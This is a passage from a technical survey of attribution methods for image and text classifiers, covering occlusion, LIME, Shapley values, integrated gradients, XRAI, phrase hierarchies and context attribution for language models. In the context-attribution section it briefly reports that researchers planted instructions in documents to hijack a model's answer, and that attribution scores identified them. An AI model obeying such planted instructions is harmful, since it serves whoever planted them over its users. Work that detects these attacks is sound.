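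The theorem ensures that lowering the cutoff keeps the regions needed at the higher cutoff, but not that the prediction stays the same, which is what a user wants. A lower cutoff adds regions, and these can change the prediction. For example, a cutoff of 0.6 might preserve the class "dog", while a cutoff of 0.4 also reveals a cat and changes the prediction.

Alkhatib and Lowry tested ResNet50 classifiers on six datasets. FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values in a single pass, was the best attribution method overall. With superpixels and standardised scores, its 95% sets preserved 91 to 97% of predictions, depending on the dataset. With single pixels, the range was 85 to 98%.

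Smaller sets are more informative. On a dataset of ten kinds of animals, the sets covered 27% of the image on average, rising to 52% at a confidence level of 99%. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, they covered 90%, so the guarantee gave almost no information about which parts mattered. Sets based on KernelSHAP covered more than 90% on every dataset.

### Cost, repeatability and totals

| Method | Model runs for 64 regions | Do repeats differ? | Do scores add up to the change in output? | Scores for the two dogs |
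| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 65 | No | No | 0 and 0 |
| LIME | Often 1,000 | Yes | Not in general | 0.5 each if unweighted |
| Shapley, 100 random orders | About 6,300 | Yes | Yes | About 0.5 each |
| Owen value on a tree | A chosen budget, such as 1,000 | No | Yes | 0.5 each |
| RISE | Often several thousand | Yes | No | 1 each; background 0.75 |
| Greedy ranking | 2,080 | No | Yes, as gains in one order | 1 and 0 |
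| TRACE alone | Up to 160 | Yes | Gives a set, not scores | None |

The number of runs matters most for large models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the image classifier Inception. Some greedy searches run the model twice per candidate, once on the selected regions and once on the rest. This probably explains why Gu and colleagues counted about 4,100 runs rather than 2,080.

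LIME's scores differ between repeated runs because each run draws new random copies, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes this as the most frequent criticism of the method. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that using fewer copies, the most effective way to save time, makes the problem worse. If the linear model misses the true outputs by 0.2 on average and each region is visible half the time, 1,000 unweighted copies give each coefficient a standard error of about 0.013. Regions whose scores differ by 0.01 will therefore often swap ranks between runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies.

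Fixing the random seed makes the result reproducible but not more accurate. A better check is to repeat the analysis with different seeds. Telnoff and colleagues did this for scanned pages and reported the average rank correlation between runs, which is a convenient summary. However, ranks don't show how much the size of the scores changes, so an analyst should also report each score's standard deviation across runs.

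Collecting more copies removes only this random error. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proves that LIME's scores approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, but that limit depends on the analyst's choices. *GLIME* (2023) compared LIME's top regions under six replacement colours. The regions' average overlap (Jaccard index) stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 copies.

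According to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), SHAP differs from the original LIME in that its scores add up to the prediction. This lets a user say that a region accounts for 0.3 of a total change of 0.8. But it is weak evidence that the individual scores are right, because scores that divided the total equally among the regions would also add up.

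### The objection about unnatural images

All of these methods run the model on images unlike any it was trained on. Occlusion alters only a small part of the photograph, but the methods that can handle the two dogs have to blank out much more. With random on/off patterns, about half of the regions are grey in a typical copy, and Shapley values also use copies that are almost entirely blank. As the previous section described, a convolutional network can respond more to the blanks than to the parts of the photograph that remain.

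Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, argue that an attribution is valid only if the data distribution supports it, a requirement that rules out LIME and the usual sampled version of SHAP. They accept that these methods instead describe the model's behaviour across the entire input space, but think such descriptions have few practical uses.

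Searches for high-scoring sets are especially prone to this problem. The RISE paper warns that revealing an oval region on a plain background may lead a classifier to predict "balloon". A random sample would occasionally include such a copy, but a search for the highest probability of "balloon" would select it. Anyone who uses a search should therefore test the final set with a different replacement value.

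To make the copies more natural, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* proposes LIME-G, which fills the missing regions with generated content but otherwise leaves LIME unchanged. The scores then also depend on the generator, as with single regions. Another option is to train a separate model for every set of visible features, which Li and Ting consider valid in principle but computationally infeasible. Like LOCO, this would also involve models other than the one in use.

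Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, scores a feature by comparing how common its value is among examples the model assigns to the predicted class with how common it is among all other examples. Because DFAX doesn't alter inputs, it avoids unnatural images, but it can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely accompanies it. If a table contains two copies of the same measurement and the model uses only one, DFAX gives both the same score.

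The disagreement over free shuffling and conditional redraws for tables also applies to Shapley values. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues defend replacing features without regard to the others, arguing that preserving the correlations confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object to the unrealistic inputs. As with tables, altered inputs are suitable for auditing a fixed model. But a score from heavily blanked images describes how the model behaves on those images, which may differ from how it behaves on ordinary photographs.

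## Scoring regions by adding up pixel gradients

Analysts can also score regions with a network's gradients, without random blanking. The simplest starting point is a plain gradient map, where the pixels with the largest derivatives appear bright.

Once the output has levelled off, such a map is a poor guide to what the model relied on. This is why the handwritten zeros described earlier had nearly blank maps.

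### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around the flat part by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, often plain black, and ends at the actual image x. A fraction α of the way along, the image is x′ + α(x − x′), which for a black baseline is the same photograph at reduced brightness. By the chain rule, the output F changes along the path at the rate

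dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

F(x) − F(x′) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫ ∂F/∂x_i dα

Each term on the right is one pixel's integrated gradient. The terms add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image, a property called completeness.

The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

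The method also handles the photograph of two dogs in which either dog alone is enough. Let d_1 and d_2 measure how visible each dog is, from 0 to 1, and let the output be min(1, d_1 + d_2). With both dogs fully visible, both gradients are 0. When both fade in together from black, the output reaches 1 halfway. Each dog's gradient is 1 until then and 0 afterwards, so each dog scores 0.5.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points. For the one-variable example, ten points at x = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2 give a score of only 0.8 (counting the gradient at the kink as 0), and a hundred points give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. They recommend adding steps if the sum of the scores differs much from the actual change in output, a check that detects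 only numerical error.

Other paths from x′ to x produce different scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because no other single path always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four corrected sets of axioms. Axioms still don't settle every case. If the output is min(x_1, x_2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients give x_1 all the credit, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these "somewhat subjective".

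### Choosing the baseline

The factor x_i − x′_i can hide important features. With a black baseline, it is 0 for every black pixel, so those pixels score 0 regardless of how the model uses them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a killer whale whose black parts stay dark on the map. It also describes a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no share of the predicted risk.

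Any constant colour has the same blind spot for its own shade. The alternatives have other weaknesses:

- **A blurred copy of the image** gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- **Random noise** is blind to different pixels each time, so the analyst has to average over many draws.
- **Other photographs from the training data**, averaged in the same way, avoid a fixed blind spot but need more samples before the totals add up.

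The article compared these options by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and found that none was clearly best. The blur baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, so its result was partly due to that similarity.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs scored 0.156 on a faithfulness measure with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with blur. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that an explicit baseline at least makes clear what is being explained, namely why the model produced this output rather than its output for the baseline. Sarpong and Commey treat both the baseline and the path as assumptions that a study should report.

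### From pixels to regions: XRAI

Maps of integrated gradients tend to be grainy, with bright specks far from the object. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) trace much of this graininess to the path along which the gradients are summed. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, but the individual gradients stayed large. These gradients should cancel out, but they point in similar directions from one step to the next, so some accumulate on irrelevant pixels.

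An earlier paper from the same Google group, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, shows how unreliable single pixels can be. The researchers built functions of two pixels with a sharp peak where both equal 127 and random lower values elsewhere. At the peak both pixels matter equally, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of 0, because of what the function did far away on the path. The two scores together still added up correctly. XRAI therefore ranks regions by their summed pixel scores:

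1. Compute integrated gradients once from a black baseline and once from a white one, and combine the two maps.
2. Divide the image into superpixels six times, from fine to coarse. Drop segments smaller than 20 pixels. The rest overlap heavily, because each segmentation covers nearly the whole image.
3. Widen every segment by 5 pixels, so that it includes both sides of its edges.
4. Start with an empty mask. For each segment, add up the scores of the pixels that are not yet in the mask and divide by the number of those pixels.
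5. Add the segment with the highest result to the mask, and repeat step 4 until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

The order in which segments enter the mask is the ranking. An analyst can stop at any area, for example to see the top 10% of the image. (A footnote says that the published results used a variant of step 4 based on the mask and the segment together, and that counting only new pixels can work better.)

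Suppose a photograph shows a bird on grass, and the probability of "bird" is 0.80 higher than for the baseline. The segmentations offer three candidates:

| Segment | Pixels | Pixel scores | Sum | Per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grass | 200 | 100 at +0.040, 100 at −0.039 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Head | 50 | 50 at +0.008 | 0.40 | 0.0080 |
| Whole bird | 150 | the head, plus 100 at +0.003 | 0.70 | 0.0047 |

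A map of absolute pixel scores would make the grass about five times as bright as the head. Summing the scores nearly cancels the blades' positive and negative values, and XRAI picks the head first. The region covering the whole bird then adds 100 new pixels with an average score of 0.003. That is still higher than the grass's average, so the body comes second and the grass last.

A negative sum indicates that a region lowers the probability of a label. If adding a dog to a picture of a cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6, the dog's pixels should total about −0.4, so the dog ranks last for "cat". Sums can mislead when a segment mixes evidence for and against a label, because the positive and negative values cancel. The finer segmentations reduce that risk if they separate the two kinds of evidence.

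Averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline may underrate grey objects. Kapishnikov and colleagues justify the pair by noting that a pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1, so every pixel has an equal chance to score. However, the two differences have opposite signs, so the scores can cancel. For a linear model with weight w, a pixel of brightness x scores w·x from black and w·(x − 1) from white, which average to w·(x − 0.5), or 0 for mid-grey. Deep networks are not linear, so the cancellation is usually partial.

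### Performance information curves

The XRAI paper introduced performance information curves to compare rankings. The test starts with a heavily blurred copy of a photograph, restores the highest-ranked pixels step by step, and runs the model at each step. The horizontal axis shows how much information has been restored, measured as the file size of the partly sharp image after lossless compression, relative to that of the original. Measuring the restored area instead would favour grainy maps, because scattered edge pixels reveal more of an object than the same number of pixels in a smooth patch.

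One version of the curve plots accuracy. The other plots the label's probability as a share of its value on the original photograph, taking the median over images. A larger area under the curve means that the ranking restored the prediction with less information. These are the 2019 results on ImageNet:

| Ranking | ResNet50, probability | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
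| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Pixels in random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

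Grad-CAM, which came closest to XRAI, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, producing a smooth, coarse heat map. The paper describes XRAI as the best method, but Grad-CAM was ahead in one column and nearly level in another. Both did much better than the pixel maps. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, beat integrated gradients with a black baseline on ResNet50's accuracy curve. The curves therefore partly measure how recognisable the restored pixels are.

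XRAI had a clearer lead when the researchers compared the maps with outlines of the objects, scoring 0.836 against 0.742 for Grad-CAM, where 1 is perfect. But that test measures plausibility, and it favors methods like XRAI whose regions already follow edges.

### What later work found

The 2021 paper repeated the probability curves on three ImageNet models, and Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than XRAI on all of them (0.763 against 0.755 on ResNet, for instance). On Open Images, another photograph collection, XRAI scored much higher than Grad-CAM (0.843 against 0.662). The paper also proposed a path called Guided IG, which changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step. XRAI with this path scored highest on all four models, though on one it beat Grad-CAM by only 0.001.

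Scoring by region doesn't suit every image. In a 2021 paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared attribution maps with experts' annotations on 165 retinal photographs. XRAI with ordinary integrated gradients did worse than the pixel scores alone (0.793 against 0.833). Signs of eye disease can be tiny, and averaging over a region dilutes their scores.

The results were different for skin lesions. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured how well maps overlapped with lesion outlines in 500 images, averaging over many cutoffs for what counts as highlighted. Like the 2019 outline test, this measures agreement with people. XRAI scored 0.184, LIME 0.141, Grad-CAM 0.115 and plain integrated gradients 0.061. With a single strict cutoff of 0.7, LIME scored slightly higher than XRAI (0.157 to 0.148). XRAI also scored much lower on small lesions (0.106) than on large ones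 (0.254).

*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) argues that the curves are noisy at the low end, because the test sorts the partly restored images into bins by compressed size and few images fall into the low bins. It proposes measuring information by visual similarity to the original instead, which fills the bins more evenly. Its results also show why areas under the curve are not comparable across papers. Black-baseline integrated gradients scored 0.087 on an Inception model with the compressed-size version, against 0.530 in the 2019 table. The models and settings differ, but that gap is far larger than most differences between methods.

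Their own method removes the part of each path step that doesn't affect the output, and it improved every curve they measured. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) reran the similarity-based test and found that the improvement was common, but on one ResNet the area for integrated gradients stayed the same.

### Compared with blanking out regions

Gradients save the most computation when compared with methods that use many random copies of an image. Aksoy ran LIME with 1,000 copies per image and integrated gradients with 25 steps. XRAI needs two baselines, so 25 steps for each would mean 50 gradient computations. Each takes somewhat more computation than an ordinary run because of the backward pass. The number of gradient computations doesn't grow with the number of regions, and trying another segmentation takes no further runs. But 200 steps per baseline would mean 400 gradient computations,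 well above the 65 runs that simple occlusion needs for 64 regions.

The analyst also needs access to the gradients, which rules out models available only through a service that returns predictions. PAIR's *Saliency Library* contains code for both XRAI and the curves.

Unlike an occlusion score, a region's XRAI score also doesn't measure the effect of removing that region alone, because the path fades in the whole image at once. In the two-dog example, each dog gets 0.5, although removing either one would change nothing. The path includes unnatural inputs of its own, since a photograph at 10% brightness may be unlike anything in the training data.

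XRAI's maps can look more precise than they are. The segmentation algorithm draws the region boundaries from the image's colours, without using gradients. Even if the pixel scores were random, the top regions would still follow the outline of a wing or a beak. A crisp edge around the bird is therefore no evidence that the model distinguishes the bird from the branch behind it. It helps to show the pixel scores next to the regions and to repeat the ranking with a plain grid instead of the segments.

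*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain predictions about whether people would see a screen element as tappable, and found that the maps took practice to read. A bright region could be text that made the button beside it look tappable, rather than something tappable itself. The paper also warns against comparing XRAI values between images, so a region that scores twice as high in one screenshot as in another doesn't necessarily matter twice as much.

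## Scoring words and phrases

Text already comes in units, so an analyst doesn't have to divide it into regions. The analyst still has to choose whether to score tokens, words, phrases or sentences, because models process text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. For example, a tokenizer might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful", while a reader wants one score for the whole word.

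How to get that score depends on the method. Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the total change in output, so the scores of the three pieces can be summed. A method that removes words should remove all three pieces at once, because removing only "un" leaves "helpful", which reverses the meaning. Some gradient scores measure only size, so they are never negative. Summing these makes words with many tokens look important, and averaging them can hide one decisive piece, so the analyst should state which they used.

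### Ways to remove a word

Leave-one-out applies occlusion to text by removing one word at a time. As with image regions, there are several ways to remove a word, and all of them can give the model text unlike anything in its training data.

| Removal | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the word | Breaks the grammar and shifts the position of every later word |
| Put a mask token in its place | The model may never have seen this token while learning its task |
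| Set its vector to zero | No word has this vector, and it may lie close to some real word's vector |
| Hide it from the attention layers | Leaves a gap in the positions; works only for models with attention |
| Substitute likely alternatives | Predictable words score near zero; substitutes bring evidence of their own |

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared all five methods on classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that first learn to fill in masked words. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated a smaller drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more familiar to the model. Hiding tokens from attention and inserting mask tokens worked best. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than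 mask tokens did. With RoBERTa, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than hiding did.

Substituting likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. That result is harder to interpret because a language model can fill the gaps with fluent words that support the other label, in which case the classifier is right to change its prediction.

Even the better methods rely on the model's outputs for inputs unlike its training data. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, an input that never occurred in the training data for this task. Each word's score compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token, which depends largely on accidents such as the random seed. Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on texts with most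 tokens removed. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average. As with images, though, retraining doesn't suit an audit.

For language models that generate text, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and describes the result as free of artefacts. That description seems optimistic, since most such models are trained to predict the next token, not to fill in masks. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead hides tokens from attention, which keeps the other tokens in their places. However, *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared hiding tokens with replacing them with random ones and found little difference for the model Mistral 7B.

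### Substituting likely words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, show why someone might prefer substitutes. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally just fills up short texts, lowered this to 0.890, although a comma expresses no sentiment. Kim and colleagues instead ask BERT which tokens could stand in that position, run the classifier on each, and average the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities:

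output without word i = Σ_w p(w | the other words) · f(text with w in position i)

Substituting "not" lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 here, so it barely affects the average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues skip those with a probability below 0.00001.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) points out that the formula gives a low score to any word BERT can easily predict from its context, however much the classifier relies on that word. Conditional importance has the same weakness. In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the average consists almost entirely of the original output and the word's score can't exceed 0.02 on the probability scale. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random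 numbers.

Kim and colleagues reported that their method beat zero erasure, but their test, like the method, replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues found that deletion did better when the test deleted words, and they found no evidence that substitution helped in four other tests. Substitution helped LIME in tests that retrained the classifier, probably because LIME removes about half of the words at once, which damages a sentence far more than removing one. For leave-one-out, then, deletion or a mask token is good enough, and natural replacements are worth using mainly when much of the text is removed.

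### The "not good" example

Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores to a two-word review and its parts:

| Words present | Output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| "good" | +1 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "not good" | −0.8 |

Leave-one-out starts from the full text. Removing "good" changes the output from −0.8 to −0.2, so "good" scores −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6. Removing "not" changes it to +1, so "not" scores −1.8. The two scores add up to −2.4, three times the actual output.

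Shapley values average each word's effect over both orders in which the words can be added. "Good" adds 1 if it comes first and −0.6 if it comes second, so it scores +0.2. "Not" adds −0.2 if it comes first and −1.8 if it comes second, so it scores −1.0. The two scores add up to −0.8, as they must, because that is the total effect of adding both words.

The methods give different scores because the words interact. The interaction is the output for both words, minus the output for each word alone, plus the output for the empty text: −0.8 − 1 − (−0.2) + 0 = −1.6.

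| | "not" | "good" | Sum | Share of the interaction in each score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each word alone | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | None |
| Shapley value | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | Half |
| Leave-one-out | −1.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | All |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. But a reader who sees "good" shaded as slightly negative or slightly positive would not learn that the model treats it as a positive word and reverses it after "not". Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) make the same point with "not interesting" in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, and argue that a phrase should have its own score, which need not equal the sum of its words' scores. Scored this way, "good" gets +1, "not" gets −0.2 and "not good" gets −0.8.

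### Building a hierarchy of phrases

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 unbroken sequences of one or more words, too many to show. Hierarchical methods pick out a few and arrange them in a tree, with single words at the bottom and the whole sentence at the top.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, build the tree from the bottom up with a method called ACD:

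1. Score every word separately.
2. Add the highest-ranking words or phrases to the tree.
3. Extend each of these by one neighbouring word, and rank the longer phrases by how much the extension changes the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree includes every word.

For "not very good", the tree first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, which "not" then makes negative.

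ACD scores a phrase by splitting the output of every layer into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else. Suppose these parts are 3 and −2 when they reach a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The total is 1, so the ReLU outputs 1. ACD applies the ReLU to the phrase's part alone, which gives 3, and assigns the remaining −2 to everything else. Scoring one phrase takes about as much computation as running the model once.

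Singh and colleagues used a tree to diagnose a wrong prediction. The model had correctly given a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to a longer phrase saying that the cast couldn't lift the film out of the ordinary. It went wrong only when it combined the two phrases, an error that scores for individual words would not have located.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, a method that works from the top down. HEDGE splits the whole text at the point where the words on the left and right interact least. It then searches both parts for the next weakest point, splits there, and continues until only single words remain. It measures interaction with the calculation from the "not good" example, averaged over versions of the text with and without the neighbouring phrases.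 To score a phrase, HEDGE replaces everything else with padding, then subtracts the model's output for the next best label from its output for the predicted label.

In "a waste of good performance", HEDGE gave the highest score to "waste of good". The phrase is not a grammatical unit, but it shows that "good" did not make the prediction positive. The published formula splits text where the interaction is lowest, not where it is closest to zero. Two words with similar meanings, such as "awful" and "terrible", have a negative interaction if either alone is enough for the prediction, so HEDGE may separate them early even though they strongly affect each other's scores.

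In one test, Chen and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from short film reviews and measured how far BERT's probability for its predicted label fell. The average drop was only slightly larger for HEDGE (0.479) than for leave-one-out (0.464), and the test uses only the single words at the bottom of the tree. Both hierarchies also contain only single words and phrases of adjacent words, so they can't isolate a pair such as "neither" and "nor".

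Jin and colleagues object that ACD's score for a phrase still depends on the rest of the sentence. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", they use a language model to generate other neighbouring words, mask "very" in each version, and average the changes in output. This measures the phrase's usual effect on the model's output, which is useful for finding general rules. Someone who wants to explain one prediction may prefer a score that depends on the sentence.

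### Gradients of word vectors

Scoring words with gradients takes less computation than removing them one by one. Gradient times input multiplies each number in a word's vector by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that number, then adds up the products. If a word has the vector (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.5), its score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

Kim and colleagues criticise such sums because positive and negative terms can cancel, leaving an influential word with a score of zero. Adding up the absolute derivatives instead gives 0.8. But the cancellation isn't necessarily an error, because if the model were linear, setting this word's vector to zero would lower the output by exactly 0.1. The 0.8 measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the vector, and doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the label.

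Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average along a path from a baseline text to the real one. The score of word i is

(x_i − b_i) · (average gradient for word i along the path)

where x_i is the word's vector and b_i the baseline's vector in the same position. Most points on a straight path correspond to no word at all. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant with a curved path that tries to avoid this. It also keeps the markers for the start and end of the text in the baseline, so that they score zero.

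### What counts as an empty text?

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero vectors, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. A black image could be a real photograph, but they acknowledge that the all-zero text baseline is not a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that this baseline produced maps with no visible pattern and suggests that the baseline may be the cause.

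*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) prefers the mask token. The padding token's vector is untrained, so it could by chance lie close to a meaningful word, while the mask token has learned to stand in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) checked how close the model's output was to zero for texts made only of such tokens:

| Number of tokens | All mask tokens | All padding tokens |
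| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 |

The mask token was nearly neutral for longer texts, but no better than padding for a single token. An analyst should run the model on whichever baseline they use and report the output.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* also avoids an empty text by giving each word its own baseline, in which only that word is masked. Since only one word changes along the path, completeness implies that the word's total score equals the output for the full text minus the output with the word masked. Before any rescaling, this is the same score that leave-one-out gives with a mask token, and leave-one-out takes one extra run per word instead of 50 or more gradient computations.

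### Attributing an answer to sentences in the prompt

A language model that answers a question from supplied documents generates a whole text, and its prompt may contain thousands of tokens. Gradient methods have to work across many generation steps, and Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that noise can accumulate over these steps. A simpler approach treats each sentence of the documents as a feature and measures how likely the model is to produce the same answer without that sentence.

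Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this task context attribution and adapt LIME to it:

1. Let the model answer the question, and keep the answer fixed.
2. Delete a random half or so of the sentences from the documents, leaving the question in place.
3. Run the model once to get the probability p of the original answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
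4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts ln(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

For a long answer, p is tiny, so ln(p/(1 − p)) is almost the same as the log-probability. The lasso allows the fit to use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences, only two of which mattered much. Deleting whole sentences damages the text less than deleting words, though it may leave a "she" with nothing to refer to.

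Testing random subsets can also reveal duplicated evidence, such as two articles that state the same fact. Leave-one-out misses it, just as occlusion missed the two dogs.

A high score means that a sentence led the model to its answer, not that the sentence supports that answer. A sentence that the model misreads should still score high, and one that states the answer may score close to zero if the model can already answer from its training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, and the planted text got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

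The method can score one statement within an answer by keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed. But if an earlier sentence already states the same fact, the model can copy it from there, and the source document will seem unimportant.

### The cost in model runs

Each run only computes the probability of an existing answer, which is much faster than generating a new one. For a prompt with 98 sentences in 14 paragraphs of seven, the numbers are:

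| Method | Model runs |
| --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 99 |
| Random subsets with a linear model | 32 to 256 |
| Paragraphs first, then the sentences of the best two | 15 on the full prompt and 15 on a shortened one |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 9,700 |

The paragraph shortcut comes from *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024). It works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 in the paper's data. Word scores don't add up this way. Removing "not good" as a unit gives −0.8, while the separate scores for "not" and "good" add up to −2.4. The shortcut can also fail when two paragraphs contain the same fact, because each scores near zero and neither is selected.

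Liu and colleagues save more time by reusing the computation for all the text before the deleted sentence, which halves the work without changing the scores. They also use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Together, their shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some cases. Using the smaller model suits quick checks better than audits, because the scores then describe that model's reliance on the text. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead learn to predict the effects of deletions from attention weights, a method covered in a later section.

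*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of evaluations need not grow with the number of tokens, even for very long prompts. Its algorithm estimates all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, with a number of evaluations proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 215 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The paper also proves that no algorithm of this type can do fundamentally better. The result assumes that interactions among many tokens fade quickly, which measurements on the small model Llama-3.2-1B supported. Each evaluation also computes higher derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals.

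## Testing whether scores match the model

Nobody knows in advance how much a large network relies on each word or region, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Most tests remove the features with the highest scores and record how the output changes. Other tests scramble the model's weights, or use a model trained to rely on a known shortcut.

### Removing the highest-scoring features

For images, the *RISE* paper introduced two curves. The deletion curve starts with the full image and removes regions or pixels in order of their scores, highest first. The insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred image and adds them in the same order. With n regions, the areas under the curves are roughly

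deletion area = (1/n) Σ_k f(image without its top k regions)

insertion area = (1/n) Σ_k f(only the top k regions)

where f is the label's probability and k runs from 1 to n. Good scores make the probability fall quickly during deletion (a small area) and rise quickly during insertion (a large area). Suppose a photograph has four regions, and removing them in order of their scores lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The deletion area is 0.2. If a random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its area is 0.45. The random order is needed as a baseline, because 0.2 means little on its own. (The curves in the XRAI paper are insertion curves that measure restored information instead of restored area.)

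For text, Sarpong and Commey describe two measures that DeYoung and colleagues defined:

comprehensiveness = f(text) − f(text without the top words)

sufficiency = f(text) − f(only the top words)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative. Without the top words the probability is 0.3, and with only the top words it is 0.8. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. High comprehensiveness is good but, confusingly, so is low sufficiency, because a value near zero means that the top words are enough on their own.

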